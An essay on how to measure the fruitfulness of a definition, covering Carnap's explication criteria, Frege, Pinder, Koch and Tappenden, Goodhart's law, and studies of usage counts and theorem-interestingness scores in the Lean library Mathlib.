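# Measuring the fruitfulness of a definition, and what goes wrong when the measure is optimized

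## Fruitfulness, proxies and Goodhart's law

Mathematicians and scientists call a definition fruitful when adopting it lets them prove, discover or explain more than they could without it. A mathematician who introduces a new kind of object, for example, will usually defend the choice by pointing to the theorems that came of it. Fruitfulness cannot be measured directly, so anyone who wants a number has to count something else, such as later theorems, shorter proofs or citations, and hope that the count rises and falls with fruitfulness.

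Definitions can have aims other than fruitfulness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), a commission that defines a border may aim at precision, a supreme court that defines "citizen" at fairness, a lexicographer at accuracy, and a mathematician at "fecundity". A surveyor can check the precision of a border on the day the commission draws it, and a reader can check a dictionary entry against current usage, but the fecundity of a new definition depends on work that nobody has done yet.

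### From "warmer" to "temperature"

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) gave the best-known account of how a researcher replaces a vague concept with a more exact one that serves a theoretical purpose better. He called the procedure explication, the old concept the explicandum and the new one the explicatum. His fullest description is the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), published in Czech as *O explikaci* (1968).

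One of Carnap's main examples is heat. He imagined an early stage of language in which people had only sorting words such as "hot", "warm" and "cold". "Warmer" was a refinement, since it lets a speaker rank two things that both count as warm. Temperature then attaches a number to each, though the number does not always match how warm something feels. *Broadening Explication* (Österblom, 2025) discusses Carnap's case of someone who enters a moderately heated room from an overheated one, and later from the cold outdoors. The room feels warmer on the second visit, but the thermometer shows the same reading. People say that they misjudged the room, not that temperature is a bad replacement for "warmer", and so the everyday word has shifted to fit the scientific concept.

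Carnap listed four criteria for a good replacement. Pinder (2017), in *Does Experimental Philosophy Have a Role to Play in Carnapian Explication?*, applies each of them to temperature:

- Similarity: people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, just as the thing that feels warmer usually has the higher temperature.
- Exactness: explicit rules govern the use of the new concept, in this case rules that refer to thermometers.
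- Fruitfulness: the new concept helps people to state general laws or theorems, as temperature does in the ideal gas law, which links the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas.
- Simplicity: the new concept is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

Carnap's third criterion is that the concept should be "useful for the formulation of many universal statements". A universal statement is a claim about every case of some kind. Carnap meant empirical laws for an empirical concept such as temperature, and logical theorems for a logical concept. He also said that a concept is more fruitful the more laws people can formulate with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* stresses that all four criteria are matters of degree. A gain on one can mean a loss on another.

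In Carnap's zoological example, fruitfulness outweighed similarity. "Fish" once meant, roughly, any animal that lives in water, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called *piscis*, covering only cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life. A concept that included whales would have been closer to ordinary usage. Carnap thought it would also have been equally exact, though Österblom doubts this because so many animals spend only part of their time in the sea. But zoologists can state more generalisations about *piscis*, because its members share many properties beyond those that define it, while animals grouped only by habitat have little else in common.

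### Why a definition has no proof

Anyone competent can check a theorem by going through its proof, but a definition has no proof to check, because it stipulates what a term will mean and a stipulation is neither true nor false. Carnap argued similarly that because the concept being explicated is vague, it makes no good sense to ask whether its replacement is right, only whether it is satisfactory and whether it is more satisfactory than some rival. In his account, the zoologists who stopped calling whales fish were changing a rule of language, not correcting a factual error, though factual discoveries motivated the change. Similarly, when the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" in 2006 that left Pluto out, nothing about Pluto itself changed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* treats the decision as a simple and largely unproblematic explication.

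In a formal system one can go further and prove that a definition adds nothing. Logicians require a definition to be eliminable, meaning that every statement containing the new term has an equivalent without it. They also require it to be conservative, meaning that adding it makes no statement in the old vocabulary newly provable. Logicians commonly credit both requirements to Stanisław Leśniewski, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions* mentions a rival attribution to another Polish logician, Kazimierz Ajdukiewicz.

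A small example shows why an ordinary definition meets both. Suppose we define a number as G exactly when it is greater than 3 and less than 10, and someone uses this definition to prove a statement S that doesn't contain the term G. If we replace "G" with "greater than 3 and less than 10" throughout the proof, the definition becomes the trivial statement that a number is between 3 and 10 exactly when it is between 3 and 10. Every other step remains valid, so we now have a proof of S that doesn't use the definition. Concepts in empirical science are seldom this tidy. For example, a rule for reading a thermometer already presupposes facts about how liquids expand.

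A computer can check this much, and it can also catch a defective definition. Suppose someone defines x to be G exactly when x is greater than y and less than 10, but never fixes y. Then 5 is G if y is 4 and not G if y is 6, which is a contradiction. A corrected version of G passes every formal test, but it is hard to imagine a mathematician having any use for it.

Sometimes one can also prove that a definition does a particular job. Standard set theory does not start with a notion of ordered pair, so mathematicians define the pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. They can then prove the condition that matters:

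⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨u, v⟩ if and only if x = u and y = v.

This proof shows that the definition works, but other constructions satisfy the same condition. This definition makes x a member of a member of the pair, an odd by-product that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The proof also does not show why ordered pairs are worth having, which depends on what mathematicians build from them, beginning with the definition of a relation. Brun (2015) makes the general point in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* that several replacements for a vague concept can be adequate, and that we have to judge each by its intended role in the theory.

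*Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, calls definitions "strictly speaking, typographical conveniences". It also says that "the definitions are what is most important", a remark quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The two claims are compatible if the value of a definition lies in what people do with it. Even when a definition makes nothing new provable in principle, it can change which theorems people think to state, which proofs they find and which patterns they notice. So when a mathematician reports that a definition let her prove more, she is describing what she could do in practice, with limited time and attention.

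### Targets, proxies and the time of scoring

Fruitfulness, the target, is how much a definition helps inquiry once people adopt it. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the target.

Even Carnap's description leaves a gap between them. He gave no rule for counting universal statements, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trivial modifications can replicate any such statement without limit. From "all whales breathe air" one can derive "all whales breathe air or sing", "all whales breathe air or fly", and so on for as long as one likes. Anyone who really wants to count has to decide which statements are distinct and which are worth counting, and whatever comes out of that decision is a proxy. (Philosophers have also objected to tying fruitfulness to laws in the first place.)

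The timing of a score matters as much as its inputs. An ex-ante score is a forecast, computed when the definition is proposed and before anyone has used it. An ex-post score draws on what happened after the definition came into use. Carnap wrote that *piscis* "promised to be much more fruitful" than its alternatives, which is a forecast, and that temperature "has proved its great fruitfulness" by occurring in many important laws, which is a judgment based on its record.

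A concept can be exact but unfruitful. Österblom relates that Carnap knew of cases in psychology where researchers had defined a quantity exactly, by describing the tests that measured it, and expected to find laws connecting it with other quantities. They found none and eventually dropped the concept as unfruitful. They could have confirmed that it was exact as soon as they defined it, but they discovered that it was unfruitful only after looking for laws.

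Researchers have several candidates for a proxy:

- the usage count, which is the number of later definitions, theorems or proofs that refer to the definition
- compression, the shortening of statements and proofs that the definition makes possible
- use in experiments, where scientists build measurements and predictions around a concept
- adoption and citations, meaning how many people take up the term and cite the work that introduced it
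- the scores that concept-inventing programs give to their own products, for instance for how interesting a new concept looks
- the rating of a model judge, a language model that rates the value of a definition, result or research idea
- success on held-out goals, which are problems that a tester fixes in advance, hides from the proposer, and then uses to find out whether the definition helps

Usage counts, experimental use and citations are ex-post measures because they depend on a definition's history. A program's score for its own concept and a model judge's rating are available at once. Compression can be measured either way, by rewriting old proofs with a new definition as soon as it appears or by waiting to see how much it shortens later proofs. A test on held-out goals can be run without any history of use, given a set of problems and a person or program to attempt them.

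### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. A proxy can track what it stands for well for years, then stop because people have started to aim at the proxy. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975.

In a call centre, the number of calls an agent handles in an hour is a fair sign of how quickly the agent solves problems, as long as nobody is watching that number. Once the manager ties a bonus to it, agents begin to hurry callers off the line, and the callers ring again because their problems are still there. The shorter calls and the repeat calls both raise the count without anyone falsifying the records, while the service gets worse.

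An author who gains from a definition's high usage count can split one theorem into ten and mention the definition in each. Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and how badly a measure fails depends on the measure, how hard people or programs optimize it, and how the score diverges from the target. A measure can fail even without deliberate gaming, because someone who picks the top scorers from a large pool of honest proposals will tend to pick some whose scores overstate their fruitfulness.

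AI systems have made this a practical problem. A language model can write well-formed definitions far faster than mathematicians can try them, and the ex-post record builds up slowly. Daniel Fahrenheit published his temperature scale in 1724, 110 years before Émile Clapeyron stated the ideal gas law. Anyone who receives ten thousand proposals and has time to try fifty must choose the fifty by some ex-ante score, and a developer who wants to train a system to propose better definitions needs a score to train it on. Either way, the score becomes a target before anyone knows whether the high-scoring definitions are any good. AI systems can also help try out definitions, which shortens the wait, but if the system that proposed a definition also writes the later proofs, the usage count partly measures that system's tendencies.

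## Philosophical arguments about what fruitfulness consists in

To judge a proxy for fruitfulness, we need some idea of what makes a definition fruitful, and philosophers disagree about what that is. They have looked to proofs, laws, researchers' goals, adoption, and mathematicians' judgment that a definition is the "right" one. Each suggests something different to count.

### Frege: definitions that proofs need

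The German logician Gottlob Frege (1848–1925) tried to show that arithmetic is part of logic, which required defining number and related concepts in purely logical terms. In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), he held that a good definition must make a gap-free proof possible, and he dismissed as worthless any definition that one could omit and "leave no link missing in the chain of our proofs".

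Frege also contrasted fruitful definitions with those that only join old concepts with "and" or "or", as when someone defines a black cat as a thing that is black and a cat. He compared joining concepts this way to marking out a region on a map with lines that are already there. Fruitful definitions draw new lines, as Schirn explains in *Frege on the Purpose and Fruitfulness of Definitions*. One of Frege's examples was the continuity of a function. A function f is continuous at a point a if for every positive number ε there is a positive number δ such that f(x) lies within ε of f(a) whenever x lies within δ of a. The parts are familiar, but the definition is fruitful because of how "every", "there is" and "whenever" connect them.

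Frege thought that nobody could inspect in advance what would follow from a definition like this. He wrote that its consequences are in it as plants are in seeds, not as beams are in a house. If he was right, we can't score a definition ex ante by simply reading off its consequences, because someone has to derive them first. He also noticed that a proof often needs several definitions, so the theorem isn't contained in any one of them. Anyone who counts theorems per definition then has to decide how to divide the credit.

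Frege's test seems to clash with the rule that every proper definition is eliminable. Frege himself wrote in 1879 that nothing follows from a definition that one couldn't infer without it. If so, omitting a definition never leaves a gap in a proof, and the test makes every definition worthless. Applying the test only to sentences that contain the defined term would avoid this result, since nobody can prove anything about "primes" without knowing what the word means. But then every definition passes if it occurs in even one proof, which makes the test trivial.

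Boddy (2021), in *Frege on the Fruitfulness of Definitions*, argues that Frege gave definitions two roles. A definition can explain a concept, and it can serve as a resource in a system of proofs, where it merely abbreviates. A fruitful definition plays both roles, and to do so it must be used in proofs of sentences that contain the defined term.

Frege's definition of number shows why this is a real demand. Two concepts have the same number when the things that fall under them pair off one to one, like the knives and forks on a properly laid table. Frege defined the number of a concept F as the extension of the concept "equinumerous with F", which is roughly the collection of all concepts whose instances pair off with those of F. Inside his formal system the definition was shorthand, but mathematicians already accepted many laws about numbers. The definition had to yield those laws by gap-free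 proofs from logic alone, as Boddy explains in *Frege's unification*, and it could have failed to do so.

On this reading, a computer could help run Frege's test by counting how many of the accepted laws for a concept follow from its definition. The system has to be consistent, because anything follows from a contradiction, and Frege's system turned out to contain one (Russell's paradox). The test also suits only definitions of concepts that people already use, since a new concept has no accepted laws to recover.

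Schirn argues that Frege abandoned the idea, and that by 1914 he regarded definitions as logically inessential, though of great psychological importance. Frege did allow that analysing a long-established term can turn an apparent axiom into a theorem, which suggests measuring fruitfulness by the number of axioms eliminated. But he preferred not to call such an analysis a definition.

### Counting laws, and why the raw count is cheap

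Rewording a single law is one way to run up Carnap's count of universal statements. An arbitrary concept can run it up without any rewording. Suppose I call a number a blip if it is 8, 30 or 77. There is no reason to group these numbers together, but plenty of generalisations about them are true:

- No blip is prime.
- No blip is a perfect square.
- Every blip is less than 100.
- No blip is equal to 1, no blip is equal to 2, no blip is equal to 3, and so on for ever, leaving out only 8, 30 and 77.

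None of the statements in the last series follows from the others by pure logic, so a rule against counting rewordings doesn't exclude them. The concept of a prime number also occurs in infinitely many true generalisations, so "blip" and "prime" tie on the raw count.

Tappenden's *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions* makes a similar point about theorems. Every theorem has infinitely many trivial consequences, so it matters whether the consequences are significant. Asking for concepts that unify many things doesn't help either, because one can contrive a predicate that applies to both milkshakes and Saturn, and nobody learns anything from a "unified theory" of the two.

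The obvious repair is to weight each statement by its importance. The fruitfulness of a definition D would then be a sum,

F(D) = Σ w(s),

taken over the statements s that D helps people to state or prove, with a weight w(s) of practically zero for "no blip is equal to 2". To compute this, someone has to work out which of the statements people would have reached without D. The hard part is the weights. Tappenden suggests that mathematicians treat a consequence as significant when it helps to answer a pressing "why?" question, though he doesn't think that explanation is all there is to significance. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, whom Pinder discusses, proposed that scientific concepts should help to answer significant questions, where the significance may be practical or a matter of curiosity. Neither proposal comes with numbers attached.

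The weights may also depend on what we want to measure. Koch, in *Carnapian Explications, Experimental Philosophy, and Fruitful Concepts*, holds that whether a piece of knowledge is interesting depends partly on whether its concepts are fruitful. If so, we can't weight the theorems without already knowing which concepts are fruitful, which is what the weights were supposed to help us find out. This circularity may be solvable, since search engines face the same problem when they rank a page by the links it gets from other highly ranked pages, and they solve for all the ranks at once. But a person can raise the scores of a large batch of definitions and theorems by writing them to refer to one another, as people have done with web pages.

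In some sciences, counting laws is the wrong way to measure a definition's fruitfulness. Evolutionary biologists measure fitness by counting offspring. Many philosophers objected that this makes the principle that fitter traits become more common look trivial, and they proposed definitions of fitness that would make it a substantive law. According to Kitcher, whose account Pinder accepts for the sake of argument, biologists explain particular cases with detailed models and data and don't need a grand principle of natural selection, so they mostly ignored these proposals. Counting laws would therefore rank the philosophers' definitions above the one biologists use.

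### Goals, and the vote on "planet"

Pinder later developed the Relevant-Goals Account of Fruitfulness. On this account, a new concept is fruitful to the extent that replacing the old one with it would, in the ordinary course of inquiry, bring researchers closer to the relevant theoretical goals. The phrase "ordinary course" excludes flukes, such as a bad definition that happens to make someone look at an old problem afresh. In science, a goal is theoretical if reaching it would improve a theory, for instance by widening its scope or making it fit better with other theories. The relevant goals are those that the person or institution has in making the particular replacement. Carnap's view is then a special case, in which the goal is to formulate universal statements.

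Pinder's main example is the International Astronomical Union's definition of "planet". Astronomers had recognised nine planets without a general definition, and then they found bodies such as Eris that closely resemble Pluto. The union considered a draft definition that, in simplified form, counted a body as a planet if it orbits the Sun and is large enough for its own gravity to have made it round. Pluto and Eris would both qualify. The adopted definition also requires the body to have cleared its neighbourhood of debris, which rules out both.

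Pinder finds two relevant goals in the union's statements. One was clearly defined names. The draft and the adopted definition meet this goal about equally well, since both leave something vague (how round a body must be, or how thoroughly it must have cleared its neighbourhood). The other was a classification that reflects astronomers' current understanding of planetary systems. The adopted definition meets this goal better.

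The astronomer Steven Soter had compared the mass of each body with the combined mass of everything else in its neighbourhood:

| Body | Ratio of its mass to the rest of its neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| Each of the eight planets | more than 5,000 |
| The largest asteroid | 0.33 |
| Eris | 0.1 |
| Pluto | 0.07 |

No bodies fall in between, and the theory of planet formation explains why. As a planetary system matures, a single body can come to dominate its region by absorbing or scattering the other bodies there. Bodies like Pluto never became dominant and now can't. The extra clause therefore tracks a difference in how these bodies developed, which the draft doesn't capture.

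On this account, a definition is fruitful only relative to certain goals. A geologist who compares the interiors of round bodies might well prefer the draft, because it doesn't matter to her what else shares Pluto's orbit. In Pinder's example, evolutionary biologists may want a classification of species that follows ancestry, veterinary scientists one that follows physiology, and bacteriologists one that serves human medicine. We could average the three groups' scores, but the result would depend on how much weight we gave each group. I think this rules out a universal fruitfulness score, though not a score for a stated purpose. Even when the goals are settled, Pinder offers no algorithm. He thinks that progress is usually qualitative, and that two researchers with the same goals can rank definitions differently without either being wrong.

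Letting the proposer choose the goals is awkward if the proposer gains from a high score. Pinder requires that the goals be ones that would improve a theory, and other people can criticise a goal as a dead end. But he also expects researchers to revise their goals as they work. This is sensible in research, but it makes the measure unreliable, since a definition can hardly fail against goals that someone has adjusted to suit it. Fixing the goals before anyone proposes a definition avoids this problem, though the score will then miss definitions whose main benefit is to show people better goals.

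People can also judge progress on some goals much sooner than on others. The union got a clear definition of "planet" by adopting one, so anybody could judge that on the day of the vote. If the goal had been to discover new laws about planets, they would have had to wait.

### Does a fruitful definition have to catch on?

In his earlier paper, Pinder treats fruitfulness as a loose cluster of criteria and argues that uptake by the relevant community is one of them. He doubts that uptake is ever enough to make a concept fruitful, but thinks it may sometimes be necessary. The astronomers wanted a common standard, and a standard that nobody uses has failed, however well designed it is. Pinder adds that people who share concepts communicate more reliably, and that sharing them lets a community know things together that it couldn't know before. For example, astronomers as a body now know that Pluto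 is not a planet, whereas earlier they had no sufficiently shared idea of what a planet was.

Koch replies that this conflates two kinds of success. A concept succeeds in theory if people would make progress by using it, and in practice if they do use it. People take up concepts because of fashion, prejudice or the influence of those who promote them. He argues that if uptake added to fruitfulness, a racist concept could be more fruitful than its rivals in a racist community precisely because it is racist. He agrees that sharing concepts can be useful, but only if the concepts are worth sharing. If the astronomers had settled on a very vague and obscure definition of "planet", spreading it would not have helped.

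I think Koch is right about most cases. If fruitfulness is how much a definition helps inquiry once people adopt it, then adoption is a condition for getting the benefit, not part of it. Standards are harder to fit into his scheme, because much of the benefit of a standard is that everyone uses the same one. It matters far more that all drivers keep to the same side of the road than which side they choose, and some choices of terminology are like that.

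The disagreement matters in practice when someone tries to increase the number of researchers who use a term. Suppose a publicity campaign doubles that number and nothing else changes. On Pinder's view, the concept may now be more fruitful. Koch's view implies that it isn't, and that the number of users has become a worse guide to fruitfulness.

Koch accepts that if members of a well-functioning scientific community are likely to adopt a concept, this is some evidence that it is fruitful, and he suggests asking them whether they would. Such a survey needs no track record, so it could score a concept before it is adopted. The score would be as good as the respondents' foresight, and Koch allows that the evidence can be misleading.

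### The pull between fruitfulness and similarity

Pinder had proposed instead asking survey participants whether the new concept captures the central features of the old one. Koch objects that the old concept would always score best, because nothing captures the features of a concept better than the concept itself.

Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck find a difficulty in Carnap's criteria. A replacement must be similar enough to the old concept to count as a replacement for it, but different enough to reveal something the old concept didn't. They call this the paradox of adequate formalization. It is related to the older paradox of analysis, in which an analysis is correct only if it is identical to the concept it analyses, and informative only if it is not.

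They illustrate the gains and losses with the history of logic. Aristotle defined a syllogism as an argument whose conclusion follows necessarily from what the speaker has laid down. This left out arguments from analogy and example, which Greek debaters used all the time. His formal system was narrower still, covering only arguments with two premises and a conclusion built from four sentence forms, such as "all A is B". Each step made the concept of a deductive argument more exact but took it further from how people argued.

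This seems better described as a trade-off than a paradox, since Carnap asked only that the new concept be similar to the old one, not identical. Anyone who designs a score still has to decide how much to penalize departures from ordinary usage. A heavy penalty would have kept whales classified as fish. If there were no penalty, someone asked for a better definition of "disease" could submit an elegant definition of something else.

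Dutilh Novaes and Reck also suggest understanding fruitfulness as a boost to people's thinking, which we can test. Their evidence comes from simple prediction formulas. In one typical study that the psychologist Paul Meehl covered in a 1954 review, trained counsellors predicted the grades of first-year students. They interviewed each student for 45 minutes and could see school grades, several aptitude tests and a personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one aptitude test did better than 11 of the 14 counsellors. A prediction formula isn't a definition, so the study is little direct evidence about definitions. But the same design could test a definition by giving two groups the same problems, giving only one group the definition, and seeing which group solves more.

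### The "right" definition in mathematics

Mathematicians often talk as if finding the right definition were a discovery. Tappenden takes this talk seriously. His main example is the Legendre symbol, a notation from number theory that looks at first like a trick.

Divide the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 by 7, and the remainders are 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1. So 1, 2 and 4 occur as remainders of squares, while 3, 5 and 6 never do. For an odd prime p, the Legendre symbol (n/p) records this information. It is not a fraction, but takes one of three values:

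- 1 if n is not a multiple of p and some square leaves the same remainder as n when we divide by p
- −1 if no square does
- 0 if n is a multiple of p

So (2/7) = 1 and (3/7) = −1.

The symbol's purpose is to state the law of quadratic reciprocity. Take two different odd primes p and q. Ask whether some square leaves the same remainder as p on division by q, then swap p and q and ask again. The two answers agree, unless p and q both leave remainder 3 on division by 4, in which case they disagree. For 3 and 7 they disagree: no square leaves remainder 3 on division by 7, but 7 leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, and so does the square 4. With the Legendre symbol the whole law fits on one line:

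(p/q) × (q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)(q−1)/4).

For 3 and 7 the exponent is 3, so the product is −1, as it should be.

A sceptic will object that the symbol only moves the several cases from the law into the definition, which makes it look rather like "blip". Tappenden replies that we can't tell from the form of a definition whether it is artificial. We have to investigate the function it defines, and this one has useful properties. For instance, (mn/p) always equals (m/p) × (n/p), so from (2/7) = 1 and (3/7) = −1 we get (6/7) = −1. The symbol also simplifies proofs. Carl Friedrich Gauss's first proof of the law had eight cases, and Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet used a slight generalisation of the symbol to cut them to two. Much later, the search for similar laws about cubes and higher powers led to Emil Artin's reciprocity law, in which a far more general function is central. For squares, that function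 is the Legendre symbol.

Some of the evidence for the Legendre symbol could be used to score it early, because the one-line statement and the multiplication rule can be checked without a long history. But a program that penalized every definition with several cases would have rejected the symbol, and the best evidence in its favour took more than a century to appear.

The definition of a prime number makes a different point. At school we learn that a prime is a number greater than 1 that only 1 and itself divide. We could say instead that a number greater than 1 is prime if, whenever it divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. Among ordinary whole numbers the two definitions pick out exactly the same primes. They come apart among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers, because there

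6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

Here 2 has only trivial divisors, so it passes the school test. But it divides the product on the right without dividing either factor. Algebraic number theorists use "prime" for the property about products, because the most significant facts about primes depend on it, and call the school property "irreducible". The two definitions agree about every ordinary number, so counting the ordinary numbers each classifies correctly would have shown no difference between them. Because the better definition and the old one agree in all these cases, the example also shows that similarity and fruitfulness don't always compete.

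Tappenden concludes that whether a definition is natural is itself a mathematical question, and that mathematicians can give substantial reasons for their answers. He thinks these judgments have the same standing as judgments about good classification in the natural sciences, so nobody should dismiss them as mere convenience. He admits that this won't persuade people who regard classifications in every science as matters of convenience. The philosopher David Corfield compares mathematical concepts with the natural kinds of science, and asks whether they depend on varying human interests.

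I find Tappenden's case convincing as a reply to the view that fruitfulness is purely a matter of taste. Mathematicians have proved that the Legendre symbol is multiplicative and that it arises from Artin's law as a special case. But some judgment is still needed. Tappenden points out that one can always construct generalisations that have a given function as a special case, and that most of them are completely uninteresting, so someone has to recognise that Artin's is an exception. Both of his examples are also famous successes that he picked with hindsight, so we can't infer from them how often mathematicians are right when they call a new definition natural.

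*History of mathematics illuminates philosophy of mathematics* (2024), a study of Bernhard Riemann's and Karl Weierstrass's approaches to elliptic functions, treats fruitfulness as a prediction, usually unspoken, that an approach will lead to further discoveries. If mathematicians mean this when they call a definition fruitful, we can check their predictions against later discoveries. To do that, we would need a record of what they said at the time, including their praise for definitions that later came to nothing.

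### What to count on each account

The accounts differ in what they would have a measurer count, and also in how soon the count is possible.

| Account | What to count | When |
|---|---|---|
| Frege, as Boddy reads him | Accepted laws about a concept that follow from the definition | Once someone has written the proofs |
| Carnap | Universal statements, weighted by importance | After people have looked for laws |
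| Relevant goals | Progress towards goals that someone fixed in advance | At once for some goals of classification, later for goals such as finding laws |
| Uptake, as part of fruitfulness (Pinder) or as a sign of it (Koch) | People who use the concept, or who say they would | At once for a survey, later for actual use |
| Dutilh Novaes and Reck | Extra problems that people solve when they have the definition | As soon as someone runs the comparison |
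| Tappenden | Explanations, simpler proofs and significant generalisations that rely on the definition | Partly at once, partly after decades or longer |

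## Counting later uses in libraries of formal mathematics

The most direct proxy for a definition's fruitfulness is the number of later theorems that depend on it. Nobody can count these reliably in ordinary mathematical writing, because authors seldom cite a source for a standard definition and their proofs skip steps that a trained reader can fill in. In a formal library, the computer accepts a proof only if every step follows from something already in the library, so it can list everything the proof depends on.

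Mathlib is the main library of formal mathematics for Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Many people contribute definitions and theorems to this single library, and others review their additions.

### One theorem and its dependencies

In Lean, a declaration is a named entry in the library, such as a theorem or a definition. One simple declaration is the theorem that no natural number is less than itself. Lean takes "n < n" to mean that n + 1 is at most n, so the proof only has to cite an earlier theorem that n + 1 is never at most n. Lean records this dependency along with two that the author didn't write, one on the declaration that introduces the symbol "<" and one on the declaration that defines "<" for natural numbers.

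We can draw these dependencies as three arrows from the theorem. If we do the same for every declaration, we get the library's dependency graph. A declaration's usage count is the number of arrows that point to it.

Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, extracted this graph from the library as it stood on 2 February 2026. It has 8.4 million arrows between 308,129 declarations, of which 79% are theorems and 16% are definitions. The average declaration has 27 uses, but at least half have one use or none.

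### What the raw count measures

Lean's compiler, which turns what people write into fully explicit proofs, inserted 74.2% of the arrows. For example, someone who proves that a + 0 = a may cite only one earlier fact, but the compiler must also determine which kind of addition "+" stands for and how to read "0", and it adds a dependency for each.

As a result, much of the top of the ranking consists of Lean's own machinery. These are some of the most heavily used declarations:

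| Declaration | Usage count |
|---|---|
| The device that interprets numerals such as "0" and "2" | 89,936 |
| Everything equals itself | 69,580 |
| If a = b and b = c, then a = c | 58,686 |
| The definition of a category | 44,487 |
| The real numbers | 26,637 |
| The definition of a topological space | 25,310 |

The reflexivity of equality, the fact that everything equals itself, ranks second in the whole library. The Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us work out a number's remainder on division by 15 from its remainders on division by 3 and 5, is not in the top 100.

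These counts are accurate, and tens of thousands of proofs do use the reflexivity of equality. But if we treat the counts as a measure of fruitfulness, reflexivity is more than twice as fruitful as the real numbers. Categories, real numbers and topological spaces also rank high, so the raw count carries some information about fruitfulness. However, it mixes central mathematical concepts with the low-level components of one programming language, which would be different in a library written for another proof assistant.

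Dropping every arrow that the compiler inserted would leave about 2.2 million, which Li and colleagues consider closer to the dependencies people intended. But dropping those arrows would also remove real uses of definitions. A theorem about addition depends on the definition of addition even if its author writes only "+", and mathematicians tend to give symbols to the concepts they use most.

Another option is PageRank, which gives a declaration more credit when its users are heavily used. The definition of a category does better on this measure because much of category theory depends on it, but the machinery for numerals still comes second. The researchers also ranked declarations by how often they lie on the shortest paths between others, which favours the construction of the real numbers. No declaration is in the top ten on all three measures, so the choice of graph measure largely determines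 which definitions rank highest.

Low counts are also hard to interpret. Of the theorems, 109,088 (44.8%) have no uses in other declarations. Some of these are results that people wanted for their own sake. Others are copies made by a Mathlib tool that takes a theorem about multiplication and generates the matching theorem about addition. In some groups of declarations that come largely from this tool, more than 80% of the theorems have no uses. The count also leaves out uses outside the library. *TheoremGraph* (2026), a later and larger graph, covers 25 Lean libraries but omits dependencies between them, even though most dependencies of the smaller libraries point into Mathlib. A definition used mainly by outside projects would look little used in such a graph.

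Li and colleagues also compared usage counts with a judgment authors make as they write, which is whether to label a result "theorem" or "lemma". Lean treats the two labels identically, but mathematicians usually keep "theorem" for major results. In Mathlib, results labeled "theorem" have 5.16 uses on average, and those labeled "lemma" have 3.52. The difference is modest, and there are many exceptions. More than a third of the results labeled "theorem" have no uses, while the lemma that two functions are equal if they always give equal values has 15,574.

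### Comparing the counts with mathematicians' choices

Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, used a later version of Mathlib to make a broader comparison. The idea was to look at which results mathematicians single out, and then to find out which measurable features predict those choices. Gangloff used three labels for theorems:

- Marked: the documentation at the top of a file lists the theorem among the file's main results. There are 3,205 of these.
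- Listed: the theorem is on one of four lists kept alongside Mathlib, such as a list of 100 famous theorems or the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
- Named: the theorem's own documentation calls it by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem". There are 1,684 of these.

The labels overlap very little. For any two, at most a tenth of the theorems with either label have both.

A program can compute the ex-ante features as soon as someone has proved the theorem. They include the length of the statement, how unlikely it is under a language model, and how different it is from earlier results. They also include the length of the proof relative to the statement, the number of subfields the proof draws on, and the longest chain of earlier results beneath the theorem. The ex-post features include the number of declarations that use the theorem, the number of subfields those declarations come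 from, the theorem's PageRank, and a measure of how much text the library saves by stating the theorem once.

Gangloff then used part of the library to fit a statistical model that gives each feature a weight, and tested the model on other files. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen selected item above a randomly chosen unselected one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Gangloff compared theorems only with others in the same subfield, so a score could not do well just by favouring subfields with more main results.

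For theorems, the ex-ante features did well, with an AUROC of 0.783 for marked theorems, 0.833 for listed ones and 0.830 for named ones. Usage features alone reached only 0.581, 0.630 and 0.634, and adding them to the ex-ante features changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. Once we know a theorem's statement and how its proof works, counting its later uses adds practically nothing to our prediction of whether mathematicians will single it out.

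The combination of ex-ante features did better than any single one. The best single feature, the length of the chain of results beneath the theorem, reached 0.725 for marked theorems. Mathematicians tended to select theorems with long chains beneath them, with proofs that are long relative to their statements, and with proofs that draw on several subfields. One set of weights for all subfields worked at least as well as separate weights for each.

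Gangloff also tried using a model as a judge, which graded each theorem from 0 for a routine technical lemma to 9 for a famous landmark. Gangloff withheld the theorem's name, which could have given away its reputation. Given only the statement, the judge did slightly worse than the ex-ante features on all three labels. Given the proof as well, it roughly matched them, except on the curated lists, where it did better. Gangloff attributes this lead to what the model had learned about the canon, the results that people teach and survey. Combining the judge with the features worked better than using either alone.

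Since many of these theorems have been famous for decades, the features and the judge might be detecting reputation. Gangloff therefore tested them on choices that people made later. One test used the curated lists as they stood at four past dates and measured how well the features and the judge predicted which theorems curators would add. The features scored 0.80 to 0.85 and the judge 0.85 to 0.89, though most of the additions were classical results that the judge could have already known were classical.

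The other test used citations in ordinary research papers. An author who cites "Theorem 3.2" of an earlier paper has chosen that result over the others in the paper. Gangloff collected such citations for 4,244 papers, in which later authors had cited 8.5% of the results by number. Within each paper, the features and the judge together reached 0.601. Using only a result's label (theorem, proposition, corollary or lemma) and whether the introduction stated it reached 0.625. Predicting which results other researchers will cite is evidently much harder than predicting which theorems will be on a list of famous ones.

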